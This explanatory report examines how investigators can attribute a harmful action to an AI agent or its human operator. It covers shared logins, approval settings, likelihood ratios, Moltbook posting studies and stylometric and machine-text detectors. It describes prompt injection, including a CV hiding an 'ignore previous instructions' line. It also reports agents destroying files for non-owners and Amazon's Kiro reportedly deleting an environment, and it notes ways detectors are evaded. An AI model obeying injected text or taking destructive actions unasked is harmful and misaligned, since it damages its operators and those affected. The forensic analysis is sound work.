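# Establishing whether an AI agent or its human operator authored a harmful action

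## What has to be established, and how evidence is weighed

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell (a command line), a web browser or an email account. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it, configures it and can send it instructions. Many agents use their operator's accounts and run on their operator's machine. If something harmful happens, a log may identify the account and the action but not whether the person or the software authored it. Attribution means working that out from other available evidence: how a text reads, how quickly the actions followed one another, what the agent's software stored, what outside companies logged, and whether anything carries a cryptographic signature.

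Take a company whose server log shows that an employee's account deleted a customer database at 3:12 on a Tuesday afternoon. The employee runs a coding agent on the same laptop, under the same account. Five explanations fit the entry. The employee may have typed the command. The employee may have told the agent to delete the database. The agent may have chosen to delete it as a step in some broader task, such as repairing a failed software update. Text from an outsider, in a web page or an email that the agent read, may have redirected the agent. Or a third party may have stolen the employee's credentials and issued the command from somewhere else. For the employee, the difference could be between losing a job and complete exoneration. (Legal responsibility is a further question, and it need not fall on whoever or whatever ran the command.)

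In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) carried out what they believe is the first forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant. They describe the central question as what the agent actually did versus what the user "requested, knew, or intended". The company in the example starts with the name of an account holder, which outside victims often lack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the case of an agent that probes a company's exposed programming interface. That company has a record of the requests but no direct way to connect them to the operator. The paper also separates harm the operator intended from harm that arises unexpectedly during a legitimate task.

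### How an agent runs, and whose login it uses

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the agent framework, turns some of that text into actions. A run starts with a trigger, which may be a message from a person, a scheduled task, a request from another agent or outside content such as an incoming email. The framework sends the model the triggering message with the model's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with specified inputs. The framework runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

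Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the cycle in its developer documentation with a one-sentence request to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. A bigger job can involve dozens of tool calls, each depending on the result of the last. The UT Austin lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* describes three layers. The model chooses the next step, the framework checks it against the permission rules and passes it on, and the operating system carries it out. In the lecture's example, a single typed request starts six separate shell processes.

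Those processes run with what the lecture calls "ordinary permissions", which makes the log ambiguous. The operating system gives a program the access of the employee who started it. Online services work similarly. UiPath, which sells automation software, explains in its documentation that a person can sign in through the browser, completing any multi-factor checks the organisation requires, and that the agent then uses the resulting session without needing the password. A successful multi-factor check is therefore good evidence that the employee was present at sign-in, but very weak evidence about who acted an hour later.

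The cycle also explains how prompt injection can redirect an agent, which was the fourth explanation for the deleted database. When a tool retrieves a web page or an email, its contents go to the model as text alongside the operator's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows that line, it has taken an instruction from someone with no access to the system. Databases once suffered widely from a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next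 token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports case studies in which people could guide agents into acting directly against their owners' interests, including by destroying files. Gruber and Hilgert quote the same work on "unauthorized compliance with non-owners", which suggests that an outsider may not even need hidden text. The company's log would show such a deletion under the employee's account, like any other.

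The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop in Washington where participants observed that authentication and logging are based on the assumption that an identifiable human carries out each action online. They warned of a growing "traceability crisis" as agents make that assumption false.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 32% said their organisation could "very clearly" distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of humans, and 68% could not. The press release's headline, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), overstates the finding by dropping the word "very", since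 the 68% presumably includes organisations that can usually tell the two apart. In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator.

The survey also calls for care because Aembit, a security vendor that sells identity and access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The answers show only how confident respondents were, since nobody gave them a disputed action and checked whether they attributed it correctly. The answers about how organisations set up their agents are probably more reliable, and they support the same conclusion: 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% use shared or generic service accounts (respondents could pick more than one arrangement). Only 36% give an agent its own identity, so the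 situation in the example, where one account has two possible actors, is common.

### Execution and decision

The five explanations differ on two separate questions. Execution concerns who or what carried out the action. Decision concerns who or what chose it.

| Explanation for the deleted database | Who or what executed it | Who or what decided on it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee typed the command | The employee | The employee |
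| The employee told the agent to do it | The agent | The employee |
| The agent chose it during a broader task | The agent | The agent |
| Outside content redirected the agent | The agent | The author of that content, by way of the agent |
| A third party used stolen credentials | The third party, or the third party's software | The third party |

In three of the five rows the agent executed the command, but the decision had a different source each time. Proving that the agent ran the deletion rules out the possibility that the employee typed the command and, very probably, that someone else ran it with stolen credentials, but the employee may still have told the agent to run it.

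For actions that an agent did carry out, Gruber and Hilgert propose a spectrum with four classes. The user may have instructed the action directly, as when the employee writes "delete the customer database". The agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction, as when the employee asks it to get rid of old test data and it mistakes the live database for part of that data. The agent may have initiated the action itself, for example by deleting the database to get a clean start when its task was only to repair an update. If the evidence doesn't show which of these happened, the action is indeterminate. They describe this sorting as interpretive work, in which investigators reason about the traces they already have and don't recover new ones.

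Many disputes are likely to be over whether an action was derived or initiated. No instruction spells out every step, so almost anything an agent does follows in some sense from what its operator wanted. An instruction to "repair the update" surely covers restarting a server, but whether it covers deleting a database depends on how broadly one reads it, and the operator and the victim will read it differently.

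Two situations are also hard to classify as either directed, meaning that the agent acted because its operator asked for or approved the action, or autonomous, meaning that the agent chose the action without the operator doing either. An agent that acts on injected text has neither followed its user nor, in any useful sense, initiated the action, so an investigator needs to record outside redirection separately. A scheduled action can be directed, although Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled runs with no preceding user message as one indicator of autonomy. If the employee set up a weekly deletion in March and it removes the wrong database in May, the deletion is directed because the employee asked for it.

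An operator may never have been asked to approve the action that did the harm, even though software can request and record approval, which makes it seem easier to establish than intention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Users can also approve a whole category of commands in advance. In either case, the operator has given general approval without seeing the particular command that did the harm. That command may also run long after the approval. Most stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code last under a minute, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

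According to UT Austin's lecture for programmers, approving a plan and accepting the result are separate decisions, and people tend to skip the second. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, describes how this tendency grows with familiarity. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Such an operator may sincerely deny having approved an action that the agent's settings allowed.

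An outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 led to a public argument that conflated these questions. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, so this was "not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

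The two accounts largely address different questions. Excess permissions explain why a destructive command succeeded, but not who chose it. Amazon argues that a manual action could have caused the same problem, but that is true of nearly any command an agent can run. The newspaper's sources did address the choice, but neither account states what the engineer asked Kiro to do or which steps, if any, the engineer approved. Bollinger and colleagues nonetheless present the incident as a case in which an agent with a routine bug-fix task "autonomously decided" to delete and rebuild the environment. Given the public evidence, "indeterminate" is the better classification. Someone with access to the instructions and approval settings could probably reach a more definite one.

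### Likelihood ratios and base rates

Few kinds of evidence settle outright whether an AI agent or its operator authored a harmful action. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop thought that probabilistic attribution might in time become an essential tool. Probabilistic attribution requires a way to state how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means that the finding is equally probable under both explanations and does not help to choose between them.

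Suppose a test flags logged actions that look like an agent's work. It flags 95% of the actions that agents carried out and 5% of the actions that people carried out. The 5% is the test's false positive rate, the share of human actions it wrongly flags. A flag is therefore 19 times as probable if the agent acted as it is if the person did. This ratio, 95 divided by 5, is the flag's likelihood ratio.

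The probability that a flagged action is the agent's depends on both the test's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that the agent carries out. If the agent carries out 1 in 20 of the actions on the employee's account, then out of 2,000 logged actions, 100 are the agent's and 1,900 are the employee's. The test flags 95% of the agent's actions and 5% of the employee's, which is 95 actions in each case. A flagged action is therefore only 50% likely to be the agent's, not 95%.

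The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the agent carries out 1 in 20 actions, the odds that it carried out this one are 1 to 19 before the flag is considered. The flag multiplies those odds by 19, which gives 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. With the same flag, the probability would be 95% if the agent carried out half of all actions and about 16% if it carried out 1 in 100.

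Choosing the base rate can be harder than running the test. Most activity on the employee's account may be human, such as emails, calendar entries and documents, while most shell commands on the same laptop may be the agent's, because one request can start six processes. The base rate for a disputed shell command should come from the shell commands, and if the agent runs 19 in 20 of them, a flag makes it more than 99% likely that the agent acted. Investigators should state which comparison group they used and why, because changing the group can move the result from even odds to near certainty without any new evidence.

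The test's two kinds of error also harm different parties. If the employee deleted the database by hand, a false flag shifts the blame to the software. If the agent did it and the test misses it, the employee may take the blame. At a base rate of 1 in 20, only about 0.3% of unflagged actions are the agent's, but the disputed action could be one of them.

Several findings together can be much stronger than any one alone. If two tests with ratios of 19 both flag an action and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 361, and a base rate of 1 in 20 becomes a probability of 95%. But independence is hard to achieve. Two tests that both respond to typing speed will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag may add almost nothing. Each ratio also assumes that the disputed action resembles the actions used to measure it, which is doubtful if a person was trying to look like an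 agent.

A likelihood ratio applies only to the two explanations it compares. The 19 in the example compares an action that the agent executed with one that the person executed. If the question is instead whether the employee ordered the deletion or the agent chose it unasked, the agent ran the command either way. The test would flag it 95% of the time under both explanations, so the ratio is 95/95, or 1. When an employee denies having given the order, the test therefore can't show whether the denial is true, however accurate it becomes.

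## What outward behaviour can and cannot show about who decided

An investigator who can't see the operator's instructions may look for clues to who chose an action in what the agent wrote, when it acted and where it posted. Researchers have tried this mostly on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Gruber and Hilgert analysed. Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion and published manifestos against humanity. Readers of these public posts couldn't see what the operators had told their agents to do.

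### The argument from hidden instructions

The March 2026 paper on MoltbookTraces, a collection of 370,737 Moltbook posts from 46,872 agents, argues that public evidence can't settle whether an agent or its operator chose any individual post. It treats who chose the post as a hidden variable with two values, autonomous and directed. An observer never sees this variable directly, only the things it affects: the post's text, its timing, the community it appeared in, and the votes and replies it received.

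A post and the reactions to it don't by themselves show whether the agent or its operator decided what to post, because the operator could have privately told the agent to write any post that it might have written unprompted. For example, an agent might choose to post a complaint about rude users in a philosophy community at 9:40. If its operator had instead told it the night before to post exactly that complaint there at that time, the text, time and community would be identical. There is no reason to expect the votes and replies to differ either, because they come from other agents, which see the post but not the instruction. Collecting more posts from the same agent doesn't help, because the operator could have privately requested each of those too.

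The argument assumes that the operator gave the instruction before the observation window (the period the observer's data covers) began, and that the observer has no access to the agent's configuration. Both assumptions are realistic for Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes how operators write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Those files stay private, and an operator can write them once and never change them.

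The researchers call their result a conjecture and argue for it by construction, as in the 9:40 example, without a formal proof. The construction is convincing for a single post, since a language model can easily copy out text that someone has given it. If an agent has written hundreds of replies to strangers, no operator could have dictated them all in advance, but a general instruction such as "argue with anyone who defends regulation" could cover all of them.

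That kind of instruction also shows that two values are too few, since, as 10a Labs points out, some operators may direct their agents precisely while others give them a lot of latitude. There may also have been no agent involved. Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that anyone with an agent's API key, the code its software used to log in, could post on Moltbook under its name. A post there therefore didn't even establish that an agent had made it.

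### Reactions too fast to instruct

According to MoltbookTraces, outward behaviour suggests autonomy in only one case, when an agent reacts to an event faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction. A slow reaction doesn't show who decided, because an operator had time to step in but may not have done so.

If the software update in the database example fails at 3:12:04 and the deletion command runs at 3:12:06, the employee has only two seconds to see the failure and type "delete the database and start again". According to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, which describes an online study of 168,000 people, most computer users type around 30 to 60 words a minute and some reach over 120. Even at 120 words a minute, typing those six words takes three seconds, without counting the time needed to read the error message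 or for the model to respond. If the deletion came at 3:20 instead, the employee would have ample time to order it, but the agent might also have spent those eight minutes trying other repairs.

However, the two-second gap rules out only an instruction typed in full after the failure. The employee could have told the agent at 2:30 to wipe the database if the update failed, and the agent would then have carried out that decision within two seconds. The employee may also have approved the deletion with a single keypress, in which case typing speed is the wrong comparison. So the exception is most useful when the operator couldn't have foreseen the event and the agent didn't need to ask for approval.

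Speed alone doesn't even show that a language model was involved. On January 31, 2026, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, with the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans". *When Agents Talk* attributes the posts to a human operator using a script. Li similarly interprets comments posted at machine speed as the output of scripts that a person controlled. A script acts quickly because someone has already written the decisions into it. A fast reply that deals sensibly with the details of an unexpected event is better evidence of an agent's own choice, since a simple script couldn't have composed it.

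### Possible explanations and probable ones

The construction shows that an operator's instructions could always explain the agent's behaviour, but not that this explanation is as probable as the agent acting autonomously. The behaviour would be useless as evidence only if it were equally probable under both explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1), which seems unlikely because operators choose instructions for reasons.

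A post that promotes an obscure cryptocurrency in which the operator has invested suggests that the operator directed it, since the agent is unlikely to have picked that cryptocurrency by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of directed posts and 0.02% of autonomous posts promote something the operator would profit from. The likelihood ratio is then 100 in favour of direction, which turns even odds into a 99% probability that the operator directed the post.

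Measuring those two percentages would take a large set of posts whose origin is known, and Li acknowledges having no such labels for Moltbook. An operator who wants to avoid blame can also choose instructions that lead to ordinary-looking posts, which pushes the ratio back towards 1. MoltbookTraces concludes that neither more data nor better classifiers can resolve the uncertainty. This is right if resolving it means reaching certainty, and probably also right for operators who take care to hide. But it looks too strong for careless operators, who may be the majority.

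An agent that airs its operator's political views in its operator's style may not have been told to, although many people would find the resemblance persuasive evidence that it was. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter posts on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style, and found significant correlations on 37 of them. The correlations were weak. The largest, for the share of capital letters, was 0.174 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

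About half of the agents had no public profile text, the only outward sign of how an owner configured an agent. In that half, 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant. Luo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use, from conversations and from files on the owner's computer. An agent could then echo its operator's opinions in a post the operator never asked for. The evidence for absorption is indirect, because an agent without a public profile may still have detailed private instructions. But while absorption remains plausible, an agent's resemblance to its operator is poor evidence that the operator ordered a particular post.

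An investigator who can read the private instructions is in a much better position, because the argument's second assumption no longer holds. The investigator can look for an instruction that produced the action instead of imagining one that could have. Gruber and Hilgert assume this access for their four classes of action, which draw on the agent's configuration, its stored knowledge, its messages and a timeline of what it did. Finding no instruction is informative only if the records are complete. Gruber and Hilgert also warn that language models are nondeterministic, so the same inputs can lead to different actions, and even a full reconstruction of the inputs may not yield a unique explanation. An agent told to repair the update might restart the server on one run and delete the database on the next. The records would still show what the employee had asked for, which is often the main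 point in dispute.

### Li's case that attribution is tractable

The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and judged attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, regards that ambiguity as a problem to solve rather than a conclusion, and argues that attribution on the site is "not inherently intractable" if one applies the right tools to the right signals. Li infers human influence from how irregularly an account posts.

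Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "attribution". In MoltbookTraces, it means establishing whether a private instruction lay behind a single action. In Li's work, it means classifying an account, over at least five posts, by whether a person seems to have been prompting it as it posted. An account's history can be informative even when no single post is, but the five-post minimum excludes 82% of the accounts in Li's data.

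Li also draws the line between autonomy and human influence in a different place. Suppose an operator writes "promote my token every day" into an agent's configuration and then leaves it alone. The agent will post on a regular schedule, so Li's method will tend to classify it as autonomous. But the operator directed those posts, just as the employee directed the weekly deletion set up in March. The MoltbookTraces argument relies on standing instructions in a private configuration, so a method that looks for live prompting can't refute it. Li concedes that an operator could also imitate an autonomous agent by sending prompts at regular intervals.

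Drawing conclusions about individual posts is even riskier than drawing them about accounts. Li states that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", referring to the post that began Moltbook's much-publicised talk of machine consciousness. The evidence is that the account posted irregularly, that the text seemed too sophisticated for an agent, and that such posts became rarer after a shutdown forced operators to reconnect their agents. Sophisticated text is weak evidence, since current language models write it routinely. The other two findings concern the account's habits and how common the topic was, and an account that a person often prompts can still post something unprompted. Li's more cautious description elsewhere of the site's viral episodes as "likely human performances" fits the evidence better.

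Classifications of accounts also depend heavily on the rule used. To check that human-run accounts weren't distorting their results, Luo and colleagues applied two filters based on posting times to the same 10,659 agents. One flagged 8.8% as likely human-controlled, and the other, deliberately more aggressive, flagged 20.1%. They had no known cases to check against, so they couldn't say which figure was closer to the truth, and they describe the real boundary as unobservable.

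### Differences between groups of agents

MoltbookTraces finds public behaviour informative in some ways, since signals from the platform separate agents into tiers of quality. To test whether the tiers matter, the researchers trained a click model, which predicts the items that a user will select. The model's AUC fell by 8.5% when agents with little validation from the platform replaced highly validated ones in the training data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen item that was selected above one that wasn't, so the model became noticeably worse at telling them apart.

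They also tracked how mentions of agents' capabilities spread between communities. They estimated reproduction numbers, which in epidemiology measure the average number of new cases each case leads to, of 1.26 to 3.53. A value above 1 means the spread sustains itself, and in their model it persisted even under aggressive attempts to suppress it. They acknowledge that agents might be arriving at the same subjects independently, and suggest testing this by removing some posts and tracking what happens afterwards.

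Neither result measures who decided on the posts. A highly rated agent may be following a detailed script from its operator, and a poorly rated one may be acting entirely unprompted. Even if researchers found that operators direct more of the posts in one group than in another, that would give only a base rate for a disputed post. If operators directed 70% of the harmful posts in some group, an investigator who always blamed the operator would be wrong about 30% of them and could not tell from the group figure which ones.

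## Writing style as evidence

Stylometry infers who wrote a text or program from measurable habits of style. Unlike the posting patterns researchers studied on Moltbook, style can be evidence about a single disputed text, if the investigator has samples to compare it with. Suppose ten minutes after the customer database disappeared, the employee's account sent every customer an email blaming a named colleague for the loss. The employee denies writing it. The investigator has emails the employee wrote before installing the agent, and a folder of drafts known to be the agent's.

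### From word counts to a likelihood ratio

The investigator first chooses features to count. Good features are habits that writers barely notice and that depend little on the subject. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are a traditional choice because they appear in every text. Short sequences of characters also work well, since they capture spelling, word endings and punctuation together. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) counts which character follows each comma, because Japanese has no strict rule about where commas go.

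The next step is to measure how far apart two texts are. A standard measure is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. It converts each word's frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average in a reference collection, so that very common words don't dominate the result. Delta is the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores.

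In the example, the reference collection could be emails by many of the company's staff. The invented figures below are uses per 1,000 words.

| Word | Reference average | Standard deviation | Disputed email | Employee's emails | Agent's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 10 | 60 | 45 | 58 |
| I | 20 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The disputed email's z-scores are 1, −1 and −0.5. The employee's are −0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the gaps are 1.5, 2 and 2, and Delta is 1.83. The agent's are 0.8, −0.5 and −1, which gives gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 and a Delta of 0.4. The email is much closer to the agent's drafts. (A real analysis would use a hundred or more words.)

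To judge how strong the evidence from a Delta of 0.4 is, the investigator needs to compare it with the distances between many pairs of texts whose authors are known. If 12% of same-author pairs and 1% of different-author pairs have distances close to 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 12 in favour of the agent having worded the email rather than some other writer from the reference group. Ghatpande and colleagues describe the numerator of this ratio as similarity and the denominator as typicality. Typicality matters because two texts may resemble each other only through being ordinary office emails.

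Calibration, which turns a distance into a likelihood ratio, is often the weakest step. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that the pairs of texts used for calibration should resemble the texts in the case, but that nobody has defined how closely. Suitable texts can also be scarce. An investigator with a threatening letter may struggle to find similar threats, and one examining a two-week-old agent may have only a few of its emails.

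### How forensic studies score their methods

Many studies report an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. This treats every answer as simply right or wrong. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) points out that if two texts do share an author, a system that returns a likelihood ratio of 1,000 has done better than one that returns 100. The usual alternative is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

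Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

LR is the likelihood ratio the system gives a pair. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, scores 1. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for a ratio of 19 is 0.07 if the pair has one author and 4.3 if it has two.

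Ghatpande and colleagues tested their methods on 2,287 Japanese bloggers, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. Their best system, which combined counts of stylistic features with scores from language models, had a cost of 0.325. A system would get the same score if it gave every same-author pair a ratio of about 4 and every different-author pair a ratio of about 1/4. Real ratios vary more, and some favor the wrong conclusion. Still, the comparison suggests that about a page of text often gives useful evidence that falls well short of proof, since a ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80%. Barlow and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on what counts as a good score.

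### Naming an author, verifying one, and detecting a machine

Ghatpande and colleagues studied verification, the task of deciding whether one particular person wrote a text. Attribution means identifying who wrote it, sometimes with no list of candidates. Machine-text detection means deciding only whether a language model wrote it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another.

Authorship attribution has improved greatly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the author of a single text without a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous, never-public reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. When given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it correctly named 76% in a sample of 2,000 reviews.

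These results depend on the model having seen the person's other writing in training. Fable 5.2 never identified who wrote a review when it rated the person's name as unfamiliar. It named the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there. This method will therefore almost never identify an employee who has published little, and the investigator will have to compare the email with known writing samples instead.

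PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, used to test verification regularly. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the organisers replaced those tasks in 2024 with Voight-Kampff, a task on detecting machine-written text. So PAN's most recent error rates are for detecting whether a machine wrote a text. An employee who proves that a machine wrote the email has not proved that this agent did, because anyone with access to the account could have pasted in text from a chatbot.

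### Error rates of machine-text detectors

In PAN's 2025 competition, 24 teams submitted detectors. The texts were mostly essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction, many of them 500 to 700 words long, and some of the machine texts came from models instructed to disguise their style. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning system wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine texts, averaged across the test collections. The runner-up flagged 2% and missed 11%. Three teams' systems flagged more than a fifth of the human texts, including one that flagged all of them. Because error rates vary this much, a detector's result is weak evidence unless the investigator identifies which detector produced it.

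Desai and colleagues report even lower rates on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, averaging about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a simple prompt, caught 97% of the wholly machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker, Pangram Labs, employs one of the researchers, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. The Gemini figures give a likelihood ratio of over 9,000, but a single error is too few to estimate such a small rate reliably. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram had labelled human. If those flags were all mistakes, the ratio would be nearer 200, but some may have been correct, since nobody could check who wrote the articles.

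The risk of mistaking human writing for AI writing also depends on which of a detector's labels an investigator counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they counted "mixed" and also accepted less confident labels.

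Averages can also hide large errors for some groups of writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as machine-written but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

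The likely reason is that these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Writing with a smaller vocabulary tends to be more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, and when it simplified the American essays, they flagged more. This is good evidence that word choice caused the errors. It's harder to say how much of the gap in other comparisons comes from language proficiency. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that non-native writers may also differ in subject matter, academic discipline and personal habits.

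The 2023 detectors are obsolete, and newer ones have far lower reported error rates. However, those rates are averages across all writers, and the rate may still be higher for people writing in a second language. A false positive here would attribute the employee's writing to the agent and shift the blame to it. If the employee writes in a second language, the investigator should therefore test the detector on the employee's own older emails before relying on it.

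### Short texts, new topics and shared drafts

Reported error rates usually come from texts of several hundred words, and shorter texts are harder to classify. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words in Desai and colleagues' collection and 43% of those over 4,000 words, although each group had only about 30 stories. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, which is longer than a typical work email. Some verification methods, however, overstate the strength of the evidence when texts are long or repetitive. Barlow and colleagues designed two corrections for this and tested them on texts of 100 to 9,500 tokens.

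A change of topic can reduce accuracy more. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier for distinguishing human solutions to problems from machine ones. All the training examples were mathematics, but 84% of the test examples came from other fields, mostly business. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.89 on held-out mathematics to 0.69 on the test. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier could have used the heading "Final Answer:", which appeared in 94% of the training samples and none of the test samples. Condrey raised the score to 0.85 by asking two Claude models to judge each solution and using the classifier only to break ties.

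Human texts on unfamiliar topics can also look like machine texts. PAN's 2025 test included 22 human texts from varied sources, and the detectors wrongly flagged 15% of them on average, which the organisers attribute mainly to the change of topic. An excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty was one of the two hardest to classify. Verification methods can limit the effect by masking words that carry meaning and comparing only grammar. Many current systems don't do this, and some of their apparent recognition of style is recognition of content. Given five keywords describing a research paper and asked to name two people who work on that problem, Claude Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked to name the author. An employee and an agent working on the same project will write about mostly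 the same topics, so content does little to distinguish them.

Text written jointly by a person and an agent is the hardest to attribute, and it is probably also the most common kind in disputes between an operator and an agent, since people often draft and edit with their agents. In the second task of PAN's 2025 competition, detectors sorted texts into six categories, including human drafts polished by a machine and machine drafts edited by a person. The best F1 score was 0.65. On a smaller sample, the leading models that Desai and colleagues tested recognised at least 96% of fully machine-written texts, but only 77% to 81% of texts in which a model had worded or reworded a person's ideas. Some of this gap comes from definitions, because one dataset counts a text as machine prose even when the model changed only about 2% of its words. A detector can't identify the author of a shared draft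 until the investigator has decided how much editing makes it the agent's.

Deliberate disguise makes writing style even less reliable as evidence. Telling a model to write like a seven-year-old fooled most of the detectors at PAN in most cases. The winning system still caught those texts but missed 42% of texts that a paraphrasing program had reworded, often garbling them. Paraphrasing also hides human authors. After Gemini reworded peer reviews that had never been public, two models' success at naming the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%.

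### Code, commits and commands

A coding agent saves changes to a program as commits, each with a short message, and may bundle them into a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to accept them. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and reported an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying the agent responsible. Every example came from an agent, so the score doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell an agent's pull request from a person's. The score is also an average dominated by the most common agents, and the classifier identified only 57% of the pull requests from Claude Code.

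Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. It separated agents from people with an F1 score of 0.89 on samples with equal numbers of each. A version that used only titles and descriptions scored 0.85, and 0.81 on projects absent from its training data. A version that used only the code scored 0.65. Among human programmers, by contrast, coding style is usually the best clue to who wrote a program. Agents seem to write fairly conventional code and to differ mainly in how they describe it.

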